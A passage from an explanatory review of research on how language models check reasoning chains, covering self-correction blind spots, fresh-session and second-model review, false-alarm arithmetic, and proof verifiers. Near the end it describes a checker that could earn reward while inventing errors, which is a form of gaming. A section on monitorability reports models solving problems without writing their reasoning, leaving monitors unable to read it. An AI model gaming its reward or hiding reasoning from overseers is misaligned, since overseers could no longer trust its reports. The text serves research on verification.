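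That clean record did not extend to natural errors. When MiMo-V2.5-Pro looked for errors in responses with correct final answers, experts agreed with only 7 of its 15 flags. These were steps that the arithmetic program had not flagged, so they excluded the errors that are easiest to confirm. A sensible approach is to have the program check the printed arithmetic and a model look for wrong rules, and to treat the model's flags as steps that still need checking.

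Giving a model a calculator may not reduce its mistakes. Most of GPT-5.4 mini's wrong answers in the engineering test were calculation errors, but offering it a Python interpreter left its score at about 86%. Turning on extended reasoning raised its score to 96%. Claude Sonnet 5 used the interpreter on two thirds of the problems and gained one percentage point, which could be chance. The models decided when to use the tool, so requiring them to use it might help more.

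Tools can do better on errors that someone has already identified. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested models on predicting how programs behave, and tools fixed 58% of the computation errors. This rate covers only known errors, so it doesn't show whether a model would have detected that it needed the tool.

Unit libraries are programs that store the relationships between units and convert between them exactly. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (Zhang, 2026) tested one on 1,500 summaries of sentences from scientific papers. The checker had to decide whether each summary was correct or contained one of four types of error. In a unit error, the dimension changes, for example from 12 nanomolar (the number of molecules in a volume) to 12 milligrams per millilitre (their mass in a volume). In a scale error, the dimension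 is right but the value is at least ten times too large or too small. The table gives F1 scores for these two types.

| Checker | Unit errors | Scale errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unit library (Pint) with a program that extracts quantities | 54.8% | 70.8% |
| Zhang's larger set of rules, using the same library | 62.0% | 61.2% |
| ModernBERT, a small model trained for the task | 92.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 95.8% | 93.8% |
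| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The library converts units exactly, so its low scores probably come from the earlier steps of finding quantities in prose and matching each one in the summary to the right one in the source. The test may also favour language models because they rewrote the sentences and assigned the labels, although human judgments matched 94% of the labels in a check of 50 items. The test also involves comparing summaries with their sources rather than checking the steps of a reasoning chain.

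Unlike a unit library, the small trained model often rejected correct summaries when their units were changed. It accepted 96.7% of correct summaries, but only 36.5% after Zhang rewrote their quantities in equivalent units, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. A checker like this would raise false alarms on reasoning chains that convert units correctly. Training the model on examples generated by the library's rules raised its acceptance of the rewritten summaries to 98.2%. Combining the two checkers' outputs didn't help, so the library was more useful for generating training examples than for checking alongside the model.

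Some conversions also depend on conventions that a unit library can't detect. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) describes a system that reads published dark matter limits from graphs and proposes adding them to a shared collection. A human expert has to approve each proposal, and none has been added so far. One paper may plot a quantity and another its square. If the quantity is a pure number, its square is too, so checking units can't determine which one the graph shows. Reading a squared value of 10⁻¹² as the quantity itself would make the limit wrong by a factor of a million.

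Data also needs to be converted exactly once. The conversion often happens in the collection's plotting code rather than in the paper, so if a system converts the data while reading the graph, the plotting code may convert it again. A fixed list of conversion rules makes such mistakes easier to prevent, but the rules work only if the data is labelled correctly.

Yuan and Ramanathan compared a fixed pipeline that uses such a list with an agent that works out each paper's conventions. On a benchmark of 329 papers, with Claude Fable 5 as the model in both, the agent succeeded on 52.6% of the curves it could be scored on and the pipeline on 20.9%. Success required nearly the same range of masses and at least 90% of the compared values within a factor of two, so an error as small as the missing distance correction would have passed. The two systems also read the graphs differently, so conversions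 can't explain the whole gap.

In one paper, the pipeline traced the plotted curve correctly but didn't apply a statistical adjustment described in the text, whereas the agent did. However, the agent's flexibility also makes it less consistent. When the researchers ran it twice on the same papers, most results barely changed, but the two largest differences came from different choices about the physical scenario and how to rescale the data.

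## What changes when the chain is the model's own?

Many ordinary language models leave errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. Models trained to reason at length mostly don't have this weakness. Checking in a fresh session has no clear advantage over checking once in the same conversation, but a strong second model finds some errors the first misses.

A self-check can fail because the model lacks the knowledge to detect the error. Suppose a model treats the tank in the earlier problem as losing 10% of its full volume instead of 10% of what is left. It will subtract 24 litres when it solves the problem, then accept the 24 litres when it checks. It would also accept the same mistake in anyone else's solution.

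A self-check can also fail because the model treats what it has already written as settled. In that case, the model would correct the loss from 24 litres to 6 in someone else's solution but leave it at 24 in its own.

A model may approve a faulty step because it lacks the knowledge to catch the error or because it treats the text as settled. The first problem calls for a better model or an outside source, while presenting the text differently may be enough to fix the second. A wrong approval looks the same in both cases, so it takes an experiment to tell them apart. A model can also know the right method and still check other people's work poorly. GPT-6 Luna usually applied the distance correction in its own radiotherapy calculations but accepted most worksheets that left it out.

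### The same error in two places

Tsui built Self-Correction Bench to separate the two explanations. In its simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the model's reply already contains the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply has the necessary knowledge, so something else must be stopping it from correcting itself.

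The blind-spot rate compares how often the model reaches the right final answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A rate of 0% means the position of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. If the model never recovers in either version, Tsui sets the rate to zero. On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot rate was therefore 1 − 42.7/99.7, or 57.2%.

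The benchmark has three parts. The easiest has 286 trivial questions, each with a wrong answer and no working. The next has 1,313 grade-school problems in which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into the solution and carried it through to a wrong answer. The hardest has 448 mathematics solutions containing real errors made by a language model other than the one being tested. The table gives average accuracy for 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering.

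| Where the error is | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own reply, with "Wait" added | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Own reply, with "But" added | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own reply, with "However" added | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across these models but varied a lot. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, so it had almost no blind spot, while Qwen3-14B recovered from only 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4% over the three parts and Claude 3.5 Haiku 52.5%. Few other closed models could be tested, because most don't let researchers write the beginning of the model's reply.

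The effect also appears outside mathematics. Four of the open models averaged 62.8% on the swapped-objects and logical-deduction chains from BIG-Bench Mistake. Qwen3-14B recovered from 99.6% of the swapped-objects errors in the user's message, but only 9.6% of those in its own reply.

These figures measure whether a model corrects itself as it continues writing, without being asked to look for errors, so they don't directly measure how well a checking pass works. A model may stop after "The answer is 3" because the reply looks complete, whereas a user's message always requires a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose text it is from the effect of where it comes in the conversation.

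The results are therefore more encouraging for self-checks than they first appear. A checking pass usually puts the finished chain into a new prompt, which resembles the version with the error in the user's message. That should remove much of the blind spot even when the same model wrote the chain, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Errors the model really made

Missing knowledge seems to be the bigger problem with natural errors, at least in small models. Tsui collected wrong solutions that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had written and left uncorrected, then gave each model its own solution in a user message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Without the olympiad-level problems in one collection, the range was 10.5–12.5%.

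In those cases, the model apparently could have done better the first time. The rest are ambiguous, because a model might notice an error and still fail to solve the problem. The sample also excludes mistakes that the models corrected as they wrote, which were probably easier to catch. Still, the contrast with the planted errors is large. A blind spot of 64.5% doesn't mean changing the apparent author would fix 64.5% of a model's real mistakes.

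The knowledge problem could become more important as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6–1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. It proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct. In other words, a strong model gets the easy questions right the first time, so most of its remaining errors are on questions it would get wrong again.

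### Why does "Wait" help?

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. This supports the view that the models could already correct many of the planted errors but didn't. But Tsui added the word only after wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

The likely cause is the text used to train these models. People who write example answers for a model usually write them without false starts. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several training collections. The typical example in five ordinary collections contained none. In two large collections of reasoning written by models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

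An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B supports this explanation. Tsui trained the model on 5,306 reasoning examples containing corrections, and its average blind spot fell by 76%. On the grade-school problems, it recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own reply, up from 1.9%. More than 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of reconsidering more than it learned any new mathematics. But its recovery from errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems, which also makes the blind spot look smaller.

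Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, measuring the average difference between a model's internal activity when an error is in its own reply and when it is in the user's message. Subtracting that difference while the model processes its own error shifts the activity toward what it would be if the user had written the error. On the grade-school problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work some other way.

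*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that, in ordinary prompts, presenting a claim as someone else's work made models flag errors more often than telling them to distrust themselves did. The gain was small for models that already caught the errors, and each setting had only 30 trials. The method also requires someone to know which claim is wrong before relabelling it, which limits its use as a check.

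### What reasoning models show

Reasoning models have small blind spots, and some are negative, which means the model recovers more often from an error in its own text than from one in someone else's. In Tsui's test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored −3% on the grade-school problems and −5% on the harder mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter version was close to zero on the harder mathematics but had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

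Models whose reasoning can be switched on and off allow a more direct comparison. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89.4%. This fits the earlier experiment with logic problems, in which the larger reasoning models nearly always reached the right answer despite wrong steps inserted into their chains.

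Models still recover from a planted error more easily than they judge their own decisions. *SIRIS* (2026) had 13 models decide whether research recommendations still held when the simulation behind them contained an error, then review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a net gain of only two.

### A proposed mathematical explanation

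*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes that the blind spot depends on whether an error's effect grows or fades as the model writes. The paper treats the error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and combines the effects of all later steps into one matrix. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue, roughly the factor by which the matrix scales the most persistent kind of disturbance. If ρ is below 1, the disturbance fades and the model can correct the error; otherwise, the disturbance persists and the model has a blind spot.

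The theory also gives a minimum strength for a word such as "Wait". Its strength, κ, lies between 0 and 1 and must exceed

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

This condition doesn't work where it is needed. The minimum is 0 at ρ = 1 and −0.2 at ρ = 1.5, so any word with any effect should remove the blind spot. In Tsui's results, though, "But" and "However" left much of the blind spot in place on the grade-school problems. The proof also derives the condition with the opposite inequality, then reverses it with little justification.

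Another problem is that the theory treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's own error as an internal disturbance, but in Self-Correction Bench both are fixed text that a researcher inserted. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions closely match measured blind-spot rates, but a good fit doesn't resolve either problem. The explanation based on training data has better support so far.

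### Does a fresh session help?

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a model finds more errors when it can't see the conversation that produced the text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each then received five planted errors, one of each type:

- a factual error, such as a wrong number
- an internal contradiction
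- a context error, which would cause trouble in the setting where someone uses the text
- a reader error, meaning wording that the audience could misunderstand
- an omission.

This is a closer test of self-review than most because the same model wrote and reviewed each text, even though the texts aren't reasoning chains and the errors were planted rather than made by the model while writing.

Opus reviewed the texts in four ways: once in the original conversation, again in that conversation, in a fresh session with only the text, and in a fresh session with the text and the original request. The table gives precision (the share of flags that matched a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that Opus flagged), followed by recall for each error type.

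| Review by Opus | Precision | Recall | Factual | Contradiction | Context | Reader | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 50% | 35% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 40% | 31% | 16% | 12% | 14% |
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 48% | 37% | 13% | 19% | 19% |
| Fresh session, text and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 41% | 31% | 9% | 14% | 13% |

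A review in a fresh session with only the text had a clearly higher F1 score (28.6%) than a second review in the same conversation (21.7%). The fresh session was not clearly better than a single review in the same conversation (27.1%), and the differences between these two were small for every type of error.

In the paper's first version, from March 2026, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. That conclusion rested on the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song later excluded one run of the same-conversation review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the advantage over a single review could easily be due to chance.

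Even the comparison with the second review involves more than a change of session. The second prompt included an instruction to concentrate on parts the model hadn't mentioned before, which encourages new complaints whether or not any errors remain. Many of the fresh reviews were also in English, while the program that scored them searched for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors. That mismatch could have lowered the fresh session's scores, though reviewing in English could also have raised them.

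The low precision also needs careful interpretation, because some apparent false alarms may be real mistakes that nobody planted, and the scoring program may have missed correct findings that were worded differently. The comparisons between reviews are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

The small benefit of a fresh session doesn't necessarily conflict with the large blind spot in Self-Correction Bench. The review prompt planned for the original conversation also included the text to check, so the errors would have been in a user's message there too. If the actual prompts, which weren't recorded, followed that plan, the experiment tested the effect of the earlier conversation, not the effect of leaving the error in the model's own reply.

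### Does a second model help?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) extended the experiment by giving the same 30 texts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows their results when the prompt also included the original request, with Opus's fresh review for comparison.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Factual | Contradiction | Context | Reader | Omission |
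|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 48% | 37% | 13% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.6% | 38.4% | 58% | 53% | 26% | 34% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6% | 24.9% | 48% | 38% | 9% | 16% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1% | 20.0% | 35% | 33% | 9% | 7% | 17% |

GPT-5.4 had higher recall than Opus for every type of error, especially contradictions and wording that readers could misunderstand, but its lead on omissions was only two percentage points. Its F1 score of 32.3% wasn't significantly higher than Opus's 28.6%, partly because a smaller share of its flags were correct. GPT-5.4's recall was 39.8% without the request, so seeing the request doesn't explain its higher recall.

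Adding a second model helps more than replacing the first one with it. In the first run, one fresh review by Opus found 56 of the 150 planted errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7%). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by two errors.

That gain doesn't prove that two different models are better than two reviews by the stronger one. On the texts that allowed both comparisons, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The first run was also among the most favourable, since the mixed pairs found as little as 44.7% of errors in other combinations of runs.

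Some evidence suggests that the models have different weaknesses. Two fresh reviews by Opus shared 52% of the errors that either found, while a review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 shared 46% on average. Opus's fresh and same-conversation reviews shared 60%, so changing the session did not appear to lead Opus to different errors. These percentages are weak evidence by themselves because they depend on how many errors each review found.

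The benefit depended on the material. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 42.1%, compared with 24.5% for Opus. On code, it found 40.0% of the errors, compared with 36.7% for Opus, but its precision was 35.6%, compared with 46.9%, so it mostly added false alarms. Each category has only ten texts, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

A weaker second model isn't a good substitute. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest precision in the table but missed four out of five planted errors. Its F1 score was 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, no better than Opus's single review in the original conversation.

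A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge, so a reviewer with older training data can mistake recent information for an invention. Song attributed 187 of the three new reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to such gaps. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent, although the model that wrote the text had information about it. These counts come from a simple keyword search, and nobody validated them.

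Planted errors may also exaggerate the benefit of checking with a second model. Song reanalysed an older collection in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B had checked their own responses, 649 of them wrong and 251 right. Replacing one of two self-checks with a check by Claude 3 Opus changed the detection rate by only half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no change. Using Claude for one check raised both detection and false alarms for GPT-4's responses and lowered both for Llama's. This pattern would appear if Claude were more or less willing to object than the original model, but no better at telling right responses from wrong ones.

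The second model is therefore most useful when it is at least as capable as the first and knows the subject, and when someone can check the errors it flags.

### Reasoning that is not written down

No reader can check reasoning that the chain leaves out. A model might work out internally that the tank ends with 54 litres, then write three steps that lead to that answer. A checker can confirm that those steps are sound, but that doesn't show that they produced the answer. If one of the steps is wrong, correcting it may not change how the model solves the next problem.

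Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December report, looked at how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. A model's chain, even a long one, therefore needn't contain all the work behind its answer, though the result doesn't show how often models leave out important reasoning when they write a chain.

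*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that models that become better at predicting text during initial training also become better at reasoning without a written chain. OpenAI's researchers expect chains to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. Checking the chain in a fresh session or with a second model won't solve this problem, because the checker can read only what the first model wrote.

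## When does a check do more harm than good?

A check lowers accuracy when it introduces more wrong answers than it corrects. The risk is highest when the model is usually right, because there are few errors to correct. In 2023, models often made their answers worse by reviewing them. Newer methods reduce false alarms by testing each reported error before acting on it, but this can take nearly 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per solution.

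### The break-even point

Suppose a model answers a share *A* of questions correctly, then checks each answer and tries to repair the ones it flags. The new accuracy depends on four rates:

- *d* is the detection rate for wrong answers.
- *c* is the share of the flagged wrong answers that the repair puts right.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate for right answers.
- *h* is the share of false alarms that end in a wrong answer.

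*h* can be below 1 because a model that reconsiders a right answer may reach it again. The check spoils *A*·*f*·*h* of all answers and repairs (1 − *A*)·*d*·*c*, so the new accuracy is

*A*′ = *A*(1 − *f*·*h*) + (1 − *A*)·*d*·*c*.

Let *d* = 0.8, *c* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.5. The check then repairs 48% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right at first, the check repairs 48 and spoils 45, so accuracy rises from 90% to 90.3%. If 950 are right at first, it repairs 24 and spoils an average of 47.5, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 92.7%.

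Gains and losses balance at

*A* = *d*·*c* / (*d*·*c* + *f*·*h*) = 0.48 / 0.53 ≈ 0.906.

Reducing false alarms can matter more than finding more errors. In this example, detecting every error would raise the break-even point only from 90.6% to 92.3%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to about 95%.

Repeating the check doesn't help a model that starts above the break-even point of 90.6% accuracy. If the four rates stay the same, each round moves accuracy 53% of the way towards that point, from above or below. In practice the rates will change, because the errors that survive one round are probably harder to find. The rates also differ between models, so 90.6% isn't a general limit.

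### How many alarms are real?

When a person reviews the flags, the share of them that are real matters more than the change in accuracy. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, the real share of the alarms is

*e*·*d* / (*e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*).

In MedPhysBench, a test of medical physics calculations, GPT-6 Luna checked a colleague's results without the working. It flagged 95% of the wrong results and 12% of the correct ones. The table applies those rates to 10,000 results.

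| Share of results that are wrong | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 4,750 | 600 | 89% |
| 5% | 475 | 1,140 | 29% |
| 1% | 95 | 1,188 | 7% |

All 18 of Luna's false alarms came with a wrong replacement value, so *h* would be 1 in a clinic that accepted its corrections automatically. With 1% of results wrong, accuracy would fall from 99% to about 88%, even if Luna corrected every error it detected. A physicist could prevent this by recalculating each flagged result, but would recalculate about 12 correct results for every wrong one.

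At the same 1% error rate, Nusrat estimates that at most 9% of alarms would be real for each of the seven weaker checkers, and 20–100% for the five strongest. The 100% figure is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra, which raised no false alarms, was tested on only 75 correct results in this format. A model that raises false alarms on 4% of correct results would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 75, and only a fifth of its alarms would be real at the 1% error rate.

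At that error rate, a checker that detects 95% of errors needs a false-alarm rate below 1% for even half of its alarms to be real. The prompt that told models to look for omissions had a 50% false-alarm rate, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real here.

### Reviews that made answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and then use the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. They also ran a version, used in some earlier studies, in which a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as one was correct. This version rules out false alarms because the models never review a correct answer.

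| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |

GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell four points after one review, so the review changed at least 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. For Llama 2, the figure is at least 30%. These two models answered only 200 questions from each set, so differences of a point or two mean little, but these drops are larger.

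The gains with the answer key are also weak evidence that the models can correct themselves. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options, and each time the key marks an answer wrong, it rules one out. Guessing at random among the remaining options for two rounds would fix half of the wrong answers. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

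The wording of the review prompt affected how much accuracy fell, but neither wording did better on both benchmarks. After one review on GSM8K, Llama 2 scored 43.5% when the prompt asked about "any serious problems" and 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, it scored 37.5% with the first prompt and 24.0% with the second.

A review can also look useful because its prompt contains instructions that the first prompt lacked. In an earlier study, models had to write text using a given list of concepts, and self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model's first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

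Using the computation for more attempts might work better than using it for checks. Copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's GSM8K answers scored 83.0% using nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%.

### Replacing the model's check with a program

If the problem is that the model raises false alarms and misses errors, an exact check should fix much of it. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, tested this with an early version of GPT-4 on puzzles that a program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the model has to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two connected ones match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task in disguised wording.

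There were 100 problems of each kind. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and either GPT-4 or the program checked it. If the solution was rejected, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another version, GPT-4 got the original question each time, with no feedback or memory of earlier attempts. The last column comes from a separate test in which GPT-4 checked prepared solutions.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program says right or wrong | Program checks 15 fresh attempts | GPT-4's detection / false alarms |
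|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 90% / 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 93% / 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 81% / 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 99% / 97% |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected almost all of them, including correct ones, and often ended with worse answers. Checking helped in Blocksworld, an exception to the paper's generally negative results, because GPT-4 had its lowest false-alarm rate there and its first attempts left plenty of errors to repair.

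In Game of 24, GPT-4 had few right answers for false alarms to spoil, so missed errors are a more likely cause of the result. The process stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer, and GPT-4 accepted about 10% of wrong ones. If every attempt were wrong and each check independent, about 81% of problems would end with an accepted wrong answer within 15 rounds. The risk from missed errors grows with each attempt, much as the risk from false alarms grows with each step of a long chain. GPT-4's feedback also contained mistakes, including expressions it presented as correct that didn't equal 24.

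Asking GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict cut its false-alarm rate in Game of 24 from 21% to 4%. It missed only 0.2% of wrong answers, and the full process solved 32% of the problems. The longer checks used 17 times as many output tokens. With the same change, however, the process solved no graph colouring problems, and it solved 53% of Blocksworld problems, slightly fewer than before.

Detailed feedback helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the program also named the first error. It made little difference in the other tasks. Most of the gain came from using a reliable program to choose among many attempts. Without that program, taking the most common of 15 answers solved 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% of the problems across the four tasks, about the same as a single attempt. Voting worked on GSM8K because the model was usually right, but it can't help much when right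 answers are in the minority.

The models in both studies are old, and the best checkers of 2026 raise far fewer false alarms on calculations. But a newer model can still introduce nearly as many errors as it fixes, as GPT-5.6 Terra did when it reviewed its choices about research recommendations.

### Rechecks that change nothing

Reasoning models check themselves without a separate prompt, and these checks more often waste time than reduce accuracy. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a model to find every point where a chain reached a possible final answer, then compared each answer with the next.

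More than 90% of the rechecks left a right answer right or repeated the same wrong answer. Usually, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17–48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

If 90% of first answers are right, even a perfect checker will confirm nine out of ten, so a high share of confirmations isn't by itself a sign of poor checking. The fact that models rarely recovered from wrong answers is stronger evidence. Two smaller models that Kang and colleagues trained on long chains of reasoning followed a wrong answer with a right one only 4–6% of the time. Adding more examples of successful corrections to the training data didn't raise that rate.

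Training models on chains with more rechecks raised their scores, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. Models trained on chains with six candidate answers scored about four points higher than models trained on chains with one.

When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer had therefore removed about a fifth of the errors. When they let the model continue to a third answer on problems that seemed likely to need it, it lost 2.9 points of accuracy and still used 24.5% fewer tokens than without early stopping.

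In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (February 2026), Long, Jiang and colleagues studied how models recheck intermediate results before reaching a final answer. GPT-5 labelled the reasoning chains and classified 85–95% of these rechecks as finding no error. The researchers then tried suppressing the rechecks. When a small classifier detected the start of one, the system inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking.

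One study compared suppressing every recheck with suppressing them selectively. The selective method looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 and suppresses the new one only if more than 80% of those changed nothing. It never suppresses a passage where the model reconsiders its whole approach. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with the reduction in tokens in brackets.

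| Model | No suppression | All rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% (11.4%) | 81.4% (8.6%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% (11.0%) | 65.8% (7.8%) |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% (12.7%) | 83.5% (8.9%) |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4–2.5 points, so the few rechecks that find errors are useful. Selective suppression left accuracy roughly unchanged. Its small gains could be due to chance, since two of the five sets contain only 30 problems each. The selective method's largest saving was 16.8%. The paper's abstract lists savings of up to 20.3% for this method, but that figure comes from suppressing every recheck on one set.

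Inserting "No need to check" sometimes triggered another round of checking. A firmer sentence with an added instruction to move on worked more often.

### Reviewing the reported errors

A false alarm does no harm if someone catches it before the model acts on it. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a system for olympiad proofs that includes such a review. One model plays every role:

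1. It writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. It checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report, without trying to fix anything.
3. It reviews the report and deletes complaints that don't hold up. This step is optional.
4. It revises the solution and returns to step 2.

The report separates critical errors, which break the proof, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the model skips the steps that depend on it and checks only the independent parts. After a gap, it treats the conclusion as true and continues. This keeps one doubtful step from leading to a string of further reported problems. If the model rejects a reported problem when it revises, it can clarify the wording instead of changing the argument.

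The system accepts a proof only after it passes five checks. Repeating a check guards against missed errors but makes a false alarm more likely. A rejected proof goes back for revision, so a false alarm wastes work but doesn't necessarily lose the proof.

Huang and Yang's system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. That is 83.3%, although the paper reports 85.7%. The same models scored 21–38% when they chose the best of 32 solutions. Human graders scored those baselines, whereas Huang and Yang support their own result with their printed proofs. An independent test by MathArena is more convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% on a 2025 university competition with the system and 57.7% without it.

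Neither comparison isolates the effect of reviewing bug reports. Huang and Yang observe that the checker seldom misses critical errors but sometimes flags nearly trivial gaps. They report neither measured rates for these mistakes nor total token use. Gemini could use up to 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, so the five final checks alone could use about 164,000.

### Training a checker not to invent errors

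*DeepSeekMath-V2* uses a second model to judge the checker's complaints. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), later systems extended this approach. One of them, Aletheia, works on research-level mathematics, using separate agents to write, verify and revise.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) first trained a checker to score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The checker's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the right score while complaining about errors that didn't exist.

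The researchers therefore had experts rate the checker's complaints, and used those ratings to train a meta-verifier. It judges whether the reported errors are real and whether they justify the score. The checker's new reward was

*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(score) × *R*(meta).

The checker's training reward multiplied the accuracy of its score by a meta-verifier's rating of its report, so an invented error lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average quality rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. But the same meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, so some of the gain may reflect how it in particular rates reports.

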